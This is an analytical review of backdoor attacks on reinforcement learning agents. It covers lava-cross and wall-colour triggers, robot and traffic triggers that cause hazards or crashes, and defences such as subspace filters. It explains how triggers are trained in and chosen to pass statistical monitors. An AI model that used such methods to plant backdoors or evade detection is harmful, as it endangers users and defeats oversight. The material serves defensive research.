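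LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld are the most similar pair, and the large gap between them is evidence for the authors' interpretation. The cross in Randomized LavaWorld occupies five of the 49 squares in view, whereas LavaWorld's trigger changes nearly everything the agent sees, at every step. But the target behaviour is also harder in Randomized LavaWorld, because the agent has to find a particular group of lava squares rather than any lava.

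The selected backdoored models in Randomized LavaWorld averaged 93% on the triggered task, so a good share must have missed the table's 95% threshold. A lower threshold would make this environment look less difficult, although Ashcraft and colleagues say that most runs there failed to reach their performance threshold anyway.

Nearly half of the LavaWorld runs failed, which is perhaps more surprising, because the trigger should be very easy to recognise when every number is far outside its normal range. But the agent also has to navigate to the lava using the altered numbers. MiniGrid represents an empty square by 1 and lava by 9. If the trigger adds 150, the agent has to distinguish 151 from 159, with a network that learned its task on numbers no larger than 10. TrojDRL's patch didn't require the agent to navigate using altered numbers or to distinguish values so far outside the normal range.

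A proper test of the authors' interpretation would keep the environment, network, budget and target behaviour the same and change only the trigger. In Randomized LavaWorld, for example, some agents could learn to enter a cross of lava and others a cross of an object that the environment otherwise never contains.

### How often the trigger appears by chance

A natural trigger has a cost that an unnatural one avoids, because it can appear while the user is testing the policy. If the trigger occurs in a random episode with probability p, the chance that at least one of n test episodes contains it is

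1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the Room Trigger, three squares with six possible colours give 6³ = 216 combinations, so p is 1/216. The End Trigger has 6⁹, or about 10 million, combinations. The exact frequency of the lava cross is harder to calculate. An 11 × 11 MiniGrid grid includes its outer wall, so excluding the start and goal leaves 79 squares for the ten lava squares. A cross therefore forms in an estimated one in 2,500 episodes, although the agent won't always see it.

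| Trigger | Chance per episode | Expected number in 1,000 episodes | Chance of at least one in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wall squares | 1 in 216 | 4.6 | 99% |
| Cross of five lava squares | About 1 in 2,500 | 0.4 | About 33% |
| Nine wall squares | 1 in 10,077,696 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| Twelve wall squares | 1 in 2,176,782,336 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005% |

A user would need about seven million test episodes for an even chance of encountering the nine-square trigger. The three-square trigger is almost certain to appear in 1,000 episodes, but the user could still overlook it. If the agent chooses the wrong object in the four or five episodes that contain the trigger, its success rate falls by only about half a percentage point. The user would have to examine the individual failures and notice that the same three colours were on the wall each time.

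These numbers hold if the policy responds only to the exact pattern, but the false activations before the close-to-trigger training show that this can be far from true. For a three-square trigger, 15 other combinations differ in just one square. A policy that also responded to those would misbehave in 16 of every 216 episodes, or one in 13.5. For the nine-square trigger, responding to patterns that differ in one square would raise the frequency to about one in 219,000, and responding to patterns that differ in up to two would raise it to about one in 10,700. A longer pattern is therefore rarer, and it stays rare even if the policy also responds to near matches.

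*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) reuses as its trigger the cross that forms when extra lava squares meet a river, and reports about 95% accuracy for both of its agents over 1,000 episodes. None of those episodes contained the trigger, so the figure doesn't measure how often the backdoor would activate by chance in ordinary use.

Some attackers may want a trigger that occurs naturally because, as Ashcraft and colleagues point out, they then don't have to arrange it. Ashcraft and Karra's 2021 paper has an extreme example in Pursuit, a game in which four agents have to surround a moving target. They rewarded a trained agent for getting one step away from surrounding the target, then penalised it for completing the move. After about 1.2 million frames of this extra training, the agent often reached the almost-surrounded position without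 finishing. A successful hunt normally passes through this position, so no attacker has to set up the trigger, but any user who watched a few games would see that something was wrong.

### What a defender could check

The simple observation checks do little to detect these patterns. Every number in a lava cross also appears in clean observations, so the cross passes a range test. About one square in eight is lava in Randomized LavaWorld. A z-score test that records each square as lava or not lava puts a lava square 2.6 standard deviations above the average, below the usual threshold of 3. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't help much either, because the environment places lava squares almost independently, so a cross gets roughly the same distance as any other five lava squares in view. A defender could search for a cross directly, but would have to guess the shape first.

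The wall colours are even harder to check, because every combination of colours on the nine trigger squares, including the trigger itself, appears only once in ten million episodes. A monitor that flagged every combination missing from its records would raise an alarm in nearly every clean episode. Testing how unusual a single observation is therefore cannot identify the trigger.

A monitor could instead look for wall-colour combinations that repeat across episodes. If an attacker used the nine-square trigger three times in 1,000 episodes, a log of the wall colours would contain the same combination three times. In 1,000 clean episodes, the chance of any combination appearing three times is about two in a million. A combination that appeared only twice would be weaker evidence, since about 5% of clean logs of that length contain one.

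Tools that inspect the network itself have done much better. Reese and colleagues report ROC-AUC scores for several research teams' detectors. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 means guessing. The average was 0.989 for Randomized LavaWorld and 0.947 for Colorful Memory. These averages exclude detectors that performed below a set threshold, so they reflect the better tools rather than a typical attempt. The networks were also small, and methods that analyse a network's weights work best on small models and with a reference set of other models.

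For checks on observations, the wall colours support Ashcraft and Karra's hypothesis that natural triggers are harder to detect. But a detector that examines the weights doesn't need observations that contain the trigger, and the TrojAI results show that a natural pattern doesn't reliably hide the backdoor from this kind of detector.

In Colorful Memory, the shortest trigger, which used only the three room squares, was the hardest for detectors to find. They classified 77% of models correctly for this trigger, compared with 92% for the others. Both figures include the matching clean models, and the first covers only 16 models. But the shortest trigger is by far the easiest to expose by testing the agent in ordinary episodes, so the two approaches complement each other.

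### Why the proofs exclude natural triggers

The most precise theoretical results on these attacks don't cover natural triggers. *SleeperNets* requires that the set of triggered states, Sₚ, and the set of normal states, S, have no state in common:

Sₚ ∩ S = ∅

The reason lies in how the attack assigns rewards. In a normal state, the agent earns its ordinary reward. In a triggered state, the attacker replaces the reward with

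1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

where the first term is 1 if the agent takes the target action a⁺ and 0 otherwise, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The subtraction cancels everything the agent would gain or lose afterwards. All that remains is 1 for the target action and 0 for anything else, so taking the target action is always optimal, however harmful its consequences. The attacker also adjusts the reward on the step before a triggered state, so that the occasional appearance of the trigger doesn't change the value of normal states.

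From this, *SleeperNets* derives two guarantees. An optimal policy takes the target action with probability 1 in every triggered state, and in every normal state it behaves as an optimal policy for the original task would. Suppose a state belongs to both sets, and the target action is to turn right but the best action for the original task is to turn left. The first guarantee requires the agent always to turn right there and the second requires it to turn left, which is impossible because the agent receives the same observation in both cases. The reward definition also gives two different values for the same state and action.

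In practice, training would produce a compromise that depends on how often each reward applies. *SleeperNets* acknowledges this but notes that an attack can still work if triggered states are rare enough in the normal environment. In Colorful Memory, the conflict is small. The two poisoned copies always show the three-square trigger, while the four ordinary copies show it once in 216 episodes, so more than 99% of the episodes with the trigger use the attacker's reward. The agent gives up its ordinary reward in fewer than 0.5% of clean episodes.

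The conflict could be much larger for the arrow in Randomized LavaWorld. Estimated in the same way as for the cross, an arrow pointing in one particular direction appears by chance in about 4% to 8% of episodes, depending on whether the surrounding squares have to be clear. If the eight clean copies keep their ordinary reward when this happens, between 14% and 25% of all episodes with an arrow train the agent to ignore it. For an agent that should respond to arrows in any direction, the share would be around half. The agent wouldn't see all of these arrows, but the conflict may be one reason so few runs in this environment succeeded. Separate convergence rates for crosses and arrows would help to test this, but Ashcraft and colleagues don't report them.

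Rathbun and colleagues also need triggered states to be separate from naturally occurring ones for Daze. If a triggered state could also occur naturally, the state wouldn't determine whether ignoring the target action would set off the simulator's random actions or be the right choice.

The requirement also helps defenders. If no triggered state can occur in the normal environment, then checking whether the environment could have produced an observation is, in principle, a perfect test for triggers. Nobody can list every possible state of a complicated environment, but range and consistency tests can identify some impossible observations. Even a complete list would not help against a natural trigger, because the normal environment can produce it.

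In their MuJoCo experiments, Rathbun and colleagues kept triggered and clean states separate by adding an artificial entry to the end of the observation to flag triggered states. The flag leaves the robot's real readings intact, so it also satisfies the other assumption in *SleeperNets*, that the clean state can be recovered from the triggered one. A sequence of colours painted over a wall doesn't satisfy this assumption, because the original colours are lost. With the flag, Daze reached success rates between 92.4% and 98.5%. The flag allows a fair comparison of attacks, which was its purpose, but a monitor could detect the trigger by watching only that entry.

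## Obstacles and cars in particular positions

An attacker can change an agent's state vector by moving the objects its sensors measure, without editing the vector itself. Every reading is then true, so the readings don't contradict each other as they do when an attacker overwrites a cart's velocity. The lava crosses and coloured walls also worked this way, but they stayed still. Objects around a robot or a car move, so a defender can also check whether they move normally.

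### Two cubes that follow a robot

In Modified Safety Gymnasium, the robot simulation of Ashcraft and colleagues, a three-wheeled robot has to drive to a green circle without touching a red one, while teal cubes move around at random. The robot's lidar measures the distance to objects in every direction, with separate sets of readings for the green circle, the red circle and the cubes.

The backdoor activates when two cubes stop wandering and stay 0.5 units from the robot, each at a fixed angle to the robot's heading. Reese and colleagues give flanking and tailing as examples of such positions. Each trigger has its own randomly chosen pair of angles, at least 30° apart. Because the cubes turn with the robot, they always appear in the same lidar entries, with nearly constant values. Ashcraft and colleagues note that overwriting those entries directly would have a very similar effect, so this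 trigger is close to the fixed-value triggers used in control tasks.

When the cubes are in position, the red circle becomes the target and the green one the hazard. Apart from a bonus or penalty at the end of an episode, the normal reward at each step is

R = (d_goal − d′_goal) − ½ α (d_hazard − d′_hazard), with α = 1 − min(d_hazard, 1)

where d is the current distance to a circle and d′ is the distance one step later at the robot's current velocity. The robot gains reward by approaching the green circle and loses some by approaching the red one when it is less than one unit away. The triggered reward swaps the two circles. Suppose the robot is 0.6 units from the red circle and more than one unit from the green one. If it moves 0.05 units directly away from red and towards green, it earns 0.06 without the trigger and −0.05 with it.

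Ashcraft and colleagues trained 80 policies in four network sizes and included all of them in the results, however well they did. In the table, success means reaching the green circle without the trigger and the red circle with it.

| Policies | Success: no trigger | Success: trigger | Average reward: no trigger | Average reward: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clean | 99% | 3–4% | 31 to 33 | −9.1 to −7.6 |
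| 40 backdoored | 98% | 98% | 31 | 32 to 33 |

The clean policies rarely drove to the red circle when the cubes were in position, so nearly all of the 98% is due to the backdoor. Network size made no visible difference, although the largest network had about four times as many weights between its hidden layers as the smallest.

The trigger was easy to learn, and nearly every Safety Gymnasium run in the wider comparison of environments also succeeded. One likely reason is that the trigger, unlike LavaWorld's, changes only the cube readings and leaves those for the two circles intact. The robot also needs no new skill, since driving to the red circle is the same task with two sets of readings swapped, and it can learn which circle to approach from the reward it gets at every step.

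Ashcraft and colleagues trained half of the models with two cubes and half with four. They expected the backdoor to be harder to learn with four, because the extra cubes might distract the agent, but they don't report separate results. The effect on final success must have been small. Even if the two-cube models succeeded every time, the four-cube models must have averaged at least 95% for the overall figure to be 98%. The extra cubes could have slowed the training, though. With only two cubes, the trigger also empties the rest of the scene, which gives the network an additional cue that is absent with four.

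### One observation or a series of observations

Ashcraft and colleagues consider the trigger in-distribution because two wandering cubes could stand in those positions by chance at any moment. But they acknowledge that a series of observations in which the cubes hold their positions around a moving robot would almost certainly be out-of-distribution. They would still call the trigger in-distribution if the series had any chance of occurring, and they leave the question open if it had none. They point out that their networks have no memory and process one observation at a time, so the problem doesn't arise in their experiments.

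The point about memory is right for the policy, but a monitor can record past observations even if the policy can't. A probability above zero is also a very weak requirement. Suppose the cubes are in the trigger positions one moment in 10,000, and their arrangement is effectively new every two seconds. The trigger would then appear by chance about once every five and a half hours of driving. The chance that it appears and lasts for ten seconds, or five arrangements in a row, would be about 1 in 10²⁰.

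If the cubes formed the trigger by chance, a policy without memory would react only until they drifted apart, usually too soon for the robot to reach the red circle. This helps keep the clean success rate high. But the attacker has to hold the cubes in place for longer, which makes the trigger easier to detect.

To see how a check over time would work, suppose that a lidar reading is 0 when nothing is in range and 1 when an object touches the robot, and that a cube 0.5 units away gives 0.83. These are invented readings from one lidar entry at five moments:

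| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cube drifts past | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.085 |
| A cube holds its position | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.006 |

At the third moment the two readings are identical, so no test of that entry at that moment can tell them apart. A range test accepts both. A z-score or Mahalanobis test might flag cubes this close to the robot, but it would also flag cubes that came this close by chance. Over all five moments, the entry varies about 13 times as much when the cube drifts past.

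A monitor should look for entries that stay constant and above 0 while the robot is moving. A constant reading alone should not raise an alarm, because an entry with no cube in its direction stays at 0, and a parked robot next to a stationary cube also gets constant readings. A person walking beside the robot could still cause a false alarm, so the usefulness of the check would depend on where the robot works. Ashcraft and colleagues did not test such a check.

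Holding the cubes at fixed angles also requires unusual movements. If the robot turns 90° on the spot in one second, a cube 0.5 units away has to travel about 0.8 units around it in that time. This is easy in a simulator, where code controls the cubes, but it would be difficult for people or vehicles. The experiments don't show how far the cubes can stray before the backdoor stops working.

The *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a public set of Safety Gymnasium agents, some of them backdoored. The set is intended for testing detectors that examine the trained models.

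### Vases that stay where they are

A check for constant readings would probably miss the trigger in *PNAct*, where the objects stand still and the robot drives around them. This study also uses Safety Gymnasium, but it concerns safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to earn reward while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a limit. The robot has to reach a goal while keeping the cost it incurs by entering any of eight hazard zones below 25 per episode.

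The map also contains five vases, normally in random places. The trigger is a cross of vases, with one at the map's origin and the other four each one unit away in a different direction. The attacker moves the vases rather than editing the robot's input. The backdoored policy should then keep reaching the goal but stop avoiding the hazards, so someone who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong.

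To train the backdoored policy, the attacker first needs a safe policy and an unsafe one that ignores the cost. The backdoored policy learns to act like the safe policy in normal episodes and like the unsafe one when the vases form the cross. Training also pushes it away from the policy it should not be copying at that moment. The table shows averages over 100 episodes for policies that saw the cross in about one in ten training episodes. The safe policy was trained with a method called RCPO.

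| Robot | Backdoored: no trigger | Backdoored: trigger | Safe policy: no trigger | Safe policy: trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Reward 18.0, cost 16.3 | Reward 24.7, cost 41.9 | Reward 19.2, cost 20.1 | Reward 18.4, cost 20.1 |
| Point | Reward 15.9, cost 22.6 | Reward 21.7, cost 45.9 | Reward 19.1, cost 26.2 | Reward 21.2, cost 26.3 |
| Ant | Reward 25.1, cost 19.7 | Reward 34.3, cost 27.8 | Reward 28.8, cost 20.4 | Reward 32.4, cost 22.0 |

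For Car and Point, the cost at least doubles when the trigger is present, while the safe policy's cost hardly changes. The backdoor is much weaker in Ant. Ant's triggered cost averages 27.8 with a standard deviation of 25.7, so 100 episodes are too few to show clearly that the true average is above the limit. When the cross appeared in only every 25th training episode, Ant's triggered cost stayed below 25 with two of the three safe-training methods.

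*PNAct* assumes that a trigger does not affect how the environment responds to the agent's actions. This is doubtful for vases, which can block the robot's path. In Ant, an unsafe policy without a backdoor earned a reward of 53.8 with the vases in random places and 88.9 with them in the cross. Some of the extra reward in the triggered episodes may therefore come from an easier map.

If the robot senses the vases by lidar, the readings change as it drives past, as they would for vases anywhere else. To detect the trigger, a monitor would have to work out where the vases stand and compare layouts across episodes. Randomly placed vases almost never form the same layout twice, so vases that repeatedly formed a cross would stand out, much like a repeated sequence of wall colours. *PNAct* tests no defences. It discusses two and considers neither applicable.

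### Speeds and distances in ordinary traffic

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) had already used other vehicles as a trigger. They put backdoors into the controller of a self-driving car meant to prevent traffic jams. The only earlier backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning in their survey was TrojDRL, which used patches on game screens as triggers.

The main experiment simulated 21 vehicles on a single-lane ring road 230 metres long. When simulated human drivers control all the vehicles, small differences in speed grow into waves of braking and accelerating. One car with a trained controller removed these waves in about 50 seconds, after which traffic moved steadily at about 3.8 m/s. The controller observed only its own car and the one in front.

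The trigger is a combination of the self-driving car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. The attacker drives the car in front and produces the trigger by slowing down. One backdoor causes congestion, and the other makes the self-driving car crash into the attacker's car so that the attacker can claim on insurance, because the driver behind is usually held responsible. The table shows the values at the centre of each trigger.

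| Backdoor | Self-driving car | Car in front | Distance | Trained response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 3.94 m/s | 3.35 m/s | 12.31 m | Brake |
| Crash, one lane | 4.02 m/s | 1.99 m/s | 2.36 m | Accelerate at 0.66 m/s² |
| Crash, two lanes | 4.49 m/s | 2.37 m/s | 2.56 m | Accelerate at 0.69 m/s² |

The congestion backdoor has a second trigger, at a lower speed, that makes the car accelerate again, which helps start a wave.

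Wang and colleagues used simulated traffic to estimate how fast vehicles go, how much distance they need and how hard they brake. They then chose combinations of these values that were physically plausible with a probability of about 95%. For the crash, they looked for situations in which the attacker's car would have to slow down anyway because it was too close to the vehicle ahead, with the self-driving car close behind. They added 800 triggered examples to 80,000 ordinary ones and retrained an already trained controller on the mixture.

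They also measured how far the triggers were from ordinary traffic. The Mahalanobis distance was 15.48 for the congestion trigger and 8.8 for the single-lane crash trigger, and 99% of ordinary observations were within 26.98. These are probably squared distances, because squared distances average about 3 across a set of three-number observations. If the figures were unsquared, the 1% of observations at or beyond 26.98 would alone bring that average above 7.

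Both triggers pass at the 99% threshold, as Wang and colleagues intended when they selected them. It is less clear whether they would pass a stricter test. If the three numbers followed a bell curve, 99% of the squared distances would be below 11.3, so the congestion trigger would fail and the crash trigger would pass. The real threshold is higher because traffic produces more extreme combinations than a bell curve would. Even at this higher threshold, a monitor would falsely flag one in every hundred ordinary observations.

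### What the traffic triggers did

Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one, a loss of about 0.2%. In the congestion attack, the attacker slowed to 3.64 m/s. The self-driving car braked at 2.1 m/s², whereas the clean controller would have accelerated gently. The car accelerated again five seconds later. Stop-and-go waves returned within about 25 seconds of the first trigger, and some vehicles came to a complete halt.

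In the crash attack, the attacker's car slowed to about 2.2 m/s for one second. The self-driving car, 2.17 metres behind and travelling at 3.99 m/s, accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and hit it about a second later. The clean controller braked at 2.98 m/s² in the same situation and avoided the crash. The attack worked from all 20 random starting conditions.

The crash was easy to cause because the two cars would have collided after 1.2 seconds if both had kept their speeds. The backdoor only had to prevent the car from braking. In the two-lane version, the car crashed even though it accelerated at only 0.09 m/s², far below the 0.69 m/s² it had learned for the centre of the trigger. A 100% crash rate is therefore weaker evidence of a well-learned response than the 98% success rate of the Safety Gymnasium policies, which had to drive all the way to the wrong circle.

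Wang and colleagues tried two detectors, spectral signatures and activation clustering, which check the training data and do not monitor a car on the road. Neither separated the triggered examples from the ordinary ones. For activation clustering, the score for how well the examples fall into two groups was 0.75 with the triggers and 0.74 without them.

A monitor that compares successive observations would also have trouble detecting this trigger. The speeds match the changes in distance because the cars really move that way, and drivers often slow down for a second. Unlike the cubes that follow the robot, this trigger is ordinary both at a single moment and over time.

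The disadvantage for the attacker is that any other driver can cause the crash by slowing down at the wrong moment. The reward comparison covers only three runs of 400 seconds, or 20 minutes of simulated driving in all, so it is weak evidence of how often the backdoor would activate by accident in months of real traffic.

### Driving manoeuvres as triggers

Five years later, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured accidental activation directly in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. Their triggers are manoeuvres by two cars near the self-driving car, such as passing it on both sides at once. They describe each manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the car enters this area between the third and fifth second". A program scores simulated manoeuvres by how well they fit the description. The attacker adds the ones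 that fit to a dataset of recorded driving, together with the target action, which is a sudden left turn or sudden braking.

At first, the backdoor also responded to manoeuvres that only resembled the trigger. For example, a policy trained to respond to two passing cars also responded to one. In these similar manoeuvres, the self-driving car failed to complete its journey 78% to 100% of the time. Chen and colleagues then added training examples of similar manoeuvres with normal driving as the correct response, like the close-to-trigger environments in Colorful Memory. This reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 13%.

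Complicated manoeuvres were harder to learn as triggers. With 10% of the data poisoned and a left turn as the target action, two cars passing at once made every journey fail on the easy, medium and hard maps. When one car braked ahead on the left while the other overtook, the failure rate was 90% on the easy map, 73% on the medium one and 56% on the hard one. Some of the failures on the harder maps would have happened anyway, since a clean policy without any trigger failed 23% of the time on the medium map and 18% on the hard one. Adding more attacking cars at the same poisoning rate also made the attack less successful.

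Chen and colleagues argue that most existing defences cannot be applied here because they look for a fixed pattern, and a manoeuvre changes from moment to moment. They tested two defences used during training. The first, smoothing the recorded paths, reduced the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the target action was braking, but left the rate at 100% when the target action was a left turn. The second, which limits the influence of unusual training examples and adds random noise, did not change the failure rate for either action.

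## Checks that compare an observation with the clean subspace

A user who downloads a finished policy can't apply defences that work during training, and may lack the resources to train a new policy. In *Provable Defense Against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang, Singla and Zhu (2022) propose a filter for this user. Before each observation reaches the policy, the filter removes the part outside the clean subspace. It leaves the policy unchanged, and the user doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

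### How the filter works

The user first runs the policy in an environment that is certain to contain no triggers. Bharti and colleagues give the example of a car owner who tests a driving policy for a few days in an enclosed facility. The user keeps one observation from each episode, because observations from the same episode resemble each other. Taking about twice as many observations from fewer episodes also worked.

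The next step is to find the directions along which these observations vary. A direction is a fixed combination of entries, for example "the second entry rises by 0.6 whenever the first rises by 0.8". If an observation has D entries, a singular value decomposition of the n clean observations gives D perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_D, ordered by how much the observations vary along them. The covariance matrix contains the same information:

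Σₙ = (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼsⱼᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D

Here λᵢ is the variance along direction uᵢ. The formula assumes that every entry averages zero, which the user can arrange by subtracting the means first. The first d directions span the clean subspace, and together they define the projection

P = u₁u₁ᵀ + … + u_d u_dᵀ

From then on, the policy receives Ps instead of each observation s. The filter discards the residual, s − Ps, and a monitor can also use the residual's length, ‖s − Ps‖, as a warning sign.

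The user has to choose d. If d is too small, the filter removes details that the policy needs, and if it is too large, the subspace includes directions that a trigger could use. Both mistakes lowered the scores in the experiments. Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with a variance of at least 10⁻¹⁰, so they discarded only directions along which clean observations hardly vary.

### An example with three entries

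Suppose an observation has three entries and every clean observation is the vector u = (0.8, 0.6, 0) multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The clean subspace is then the line along u, and u has length 1. Projecting an observation onto this line means multiplying its entries by those of u, adding the products, and multiplying u by the sum.

| Observation | Projection | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|
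| (0.8, 0.6, 0), clean | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 2), third entry changed | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 2 |
| (1.6, 1.2, 0), first two entries doubled | (1.6, 1.2, 0) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0, 0), second entry set to 0 | (0.512, 0.384, 0) | 0.48 |

For (0.8, 0.6, 2), the sum is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0 = 1, so the projection is (0.8, 0.6, 0). The filter fully repairs the observation, and the residual of 2 would also have raised an alarm.

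The observation (1.6, 1.2, 0) lies on the line, so the filter leaves it unchanged and the residual is zero. A range test would reject it because its first entry is twice the largest clean value. The projection checks only an observation's direction, not how far along the line it lies.

In the last row, the attacker has overwritten one entry with an ordinary value. A range test accepts the altered observation, but the residual of 0.48 reveals the change. The repair is still wrong, because the policy receives 0.64 times u, a normal observation that doesn't match the agent's actual situation.

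### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theorem compares V\*, the expected return of the best policy in a clean environment, with V_P, the expected return of the filtered policy under attack. Given enough clean observations, it holds with high probability that

V\* − V_P ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

The first term is the loss from discarding some clean variation, and it remains however much data is used. L bounds how quickly the policy's action probabilities change as the observation changes, and γ is the discount factor. The second term, ε, is the error in estimating the subspace from a limited sample, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

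The proof assumes that the backdoored policy is as good as the best policy when no trigger is present, and that it responds smoothly to changes in its input. It also assumes that clean observations rarely take extreme values and that triggered ones stay limited in size on average. The most important assumption is that the attacker can change an observation only along directions outside the clean subspace. Within that limit, the attacker can choose a different trigger at every step and base it on the whole episode so far.

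The proof relies mainly on this last assumption. Projection is linear, so the projection of a triggered observation is the projection of the clean observation plus that of the change. If the change lies entirely outside the subspace, its projection is zero and the filter removes the trigger. The rest of the proof bounds the damage that the filter itself does. The assumption rules out the last two rows of the example, but a real attacker need not satisfy it.

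The guarantee is also of little use for deciding how much data to collect. Suppose γ is 0.99, L is 1 and the reward is at most 1 per step, so no policy can earn more than 100. The first term is then 10,000 times the square root of the discarded variance, and the bound is uninformative unless that variance is below 0.0001. Bharti and colleagues' rule for Breakout meets this condition, since about 8,200 discarded directions with variances below 10⁻¹⁰ give a first term of at most about 9. The sample size is the bigger problem. To bring ε down to 10 for an observation with 32 entries, the theorem requires at least 32 million clean observations, even if all its other constants equal 1, whereas a couple of dozen were enough in the experiments.

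### Results in two Atari games

Those 32 entries belong to a version of Boxing in which the agent sees eight bytes of the console's memory at each of the last four steps. The trigger sets a byte that is always 0 in clean play to 255. The backdoored agent then walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back. Clean observations varied along 24 directions.

In Breakout, the agent sees the usual 28,224 pixels, and the trigger is a 6×6 square near the top left of the playing area. When the square appears, the agent stops moving and soon loses its lives. The filter kept about 20,000 directions.

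Bharti and colleagues fitted the filter to between 1 and 24 clean observations in Boxing and between 2,048 and 36,864 in Breakout. They published the scores only as curves, with each point averaging 20 episodes. In both games the trigger sharply lowered the unfiltered policy's score. The filtered policy scored higher as the number of clean observations grew, and eventually did as well with the trigger as the unfiltered policy did without it.

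A set of n observations can span at most n directions, so the user needs at least 24 observations to find all 24 directions in Boxing and about 20,000 to find those in Breakout. With fewer, the filter discards some of the game's directions.

The Boxing trigger is also easy to detect with other checks. A range test would flag a value of 255 in a byte that is otherwise always 0, and the user could repair the observation by setting the byte back to 0. Projection has an advantage when each entry is normal on its own but the entries break a fixed proportion between them, as in the last row of the example.

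Yu and colleagues later tested the filter against TrojDRL's backdoors and reported average scores over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | No trigger, unfiltered | No trigger, filtered | Trigger, unfiltered | Trigger, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | 114.1 | 428.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | 141.2 | 825.1 |

In Breakout, the filtered policy scored about the same with and without the trigger, so the filter seems to have removed it. But the filter also halved the policy's normal score, which is what happens when a filter keeps too few directions. In their timing test, Yu and colleagues fitted the filter to 10 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, which gives no more than 20,000 observations, many of them nearly identical. If the scores come from the same set-up, they probably understate what the filter can do. In Space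 Invaders, the filtered policy scored higher with the trigger than without it. This is harder to explain, because a filter that only removed the trigger would not have that effect.

The filter is also slow on images. Running 1,000 episodes took 1.29 hours with it and 13.75 minutes without. It multiplies each observation by a 28,224 × 28,224 matrix, which takes about 800 million multiplications. For a control task whose observations have a dozen entries, the calculation takes almost no time. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* reports that the procedure ran for several days, longer than the agent's training, and that it failed against a missing brick in Breakout, a trigger inside the clean subspace.

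### The residual as an alarm in a radio network

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) applied the filter to the controllers of mobile phone networks and also used the residual to detect triggers. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), an operator can install control programs from outside vendors. These programs read measurements from the network and adjust it every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. An observation contains eight measurements, such as bit rate, error rate and signal strength, for each of the last 20 steps, or 160 entries in total.

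The controller in the experiments has only two actions, one that maintains the quality of service and one that degrades it. Uddin and colleagues trained backdoored controllers with adapted versions of four attacks: TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept, which plants invented experiences in the agent's training data. When the trigger was present, the controllers chose the harmful action and their return fell from about 0.2 to as low as −4.7. Most of this loss came from a penalty the researchers attached to the harmful action. When they set the penalty to zero in a test, the return under attack was −0.16.

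The clean subspace had 20 directions and was fitted to 2,048 clean observations. With the filter in place, all four controllers recovered 100% of the lost return. The residual also separated triggered observations from clean ones, with ROC-AUC scores between 0.98 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance.

The alarm goes off when a residual exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean residuals, so about 1% of clean observations cause a false alarm. For a controller that acts every 100 milliseconds, that is an average of one false alarm every ten seconds. The rate could rise if the network's traffic changed, since all the data come from a single recorded scenario. Uddin and colleagues don't report the false alarm rate on new data or the share of triggered observations that exceeds the threshold.

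Recovery stayed at 100% when they reduced the number of clean observations from 2,048 to 8. This is good news for the filter but not for the alarm. After subtracting their mean, eight observations span at most seven directions, so all of them fit exactly into a subspace of 20. Their residuals are then zero, the threshold is zero too, and almost every new observation sets off the alarm. (In some places Uddin and colleagues describe the eight as episodes, which would contain many more observations.)

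Full recovery is also less impressive because the best action in this task is always the same. A filter that replaced every observation with the average clean observation would presumably achieve full recovery too. One of the paper's results supports this: when 10% of the data used for fitting contained triggers, recovery was still 100%, even though the fitted subspace was almost perpendicular to the original one, at an average angle of 79°. The averaging filter would work badly for a Breakout agent, which has to see where the ball is.

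### Triggers placed outside the subspace

Uddin and colleagues did place these triggers outside the clean subspace. They start from a disturbance Δ(s) that imitates a poor connection, with lower bit rates and higher error rates. Before adding it to the observation, they remove the part that lies inside the subspace:

δ(s) = s + (I − P)Δ(s)

Here I is the identity matrix. Projecting δ(s) gives Ps whatever the disturbance was, so the filter was almost certain to remove the trigger. A real attacker has no reason to take this step, because it only helps the defender.

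The experiments also tested the full disturbance. The table shows how much of each trigger lay outside the clean subspace and how much of the lost return each of two filters recovered.

| Attack | Share outside the subspace | Recovery with projection | Recovery with an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
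| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The share outside is a ratio of lengths:

share outside = ‖(I − P)Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

The squares of the shares outside and inside the subspace add up to 1, so the shares themselves can add up to more than 1. The SleeperNets trigger has 67% of its length outside the subspace and 74% inside, and the inside part was evidently enough to activate the backdoor most of the time. In the three-entry example, the change made by overwriting the second entry has 80% of its length outside and 60% inside.

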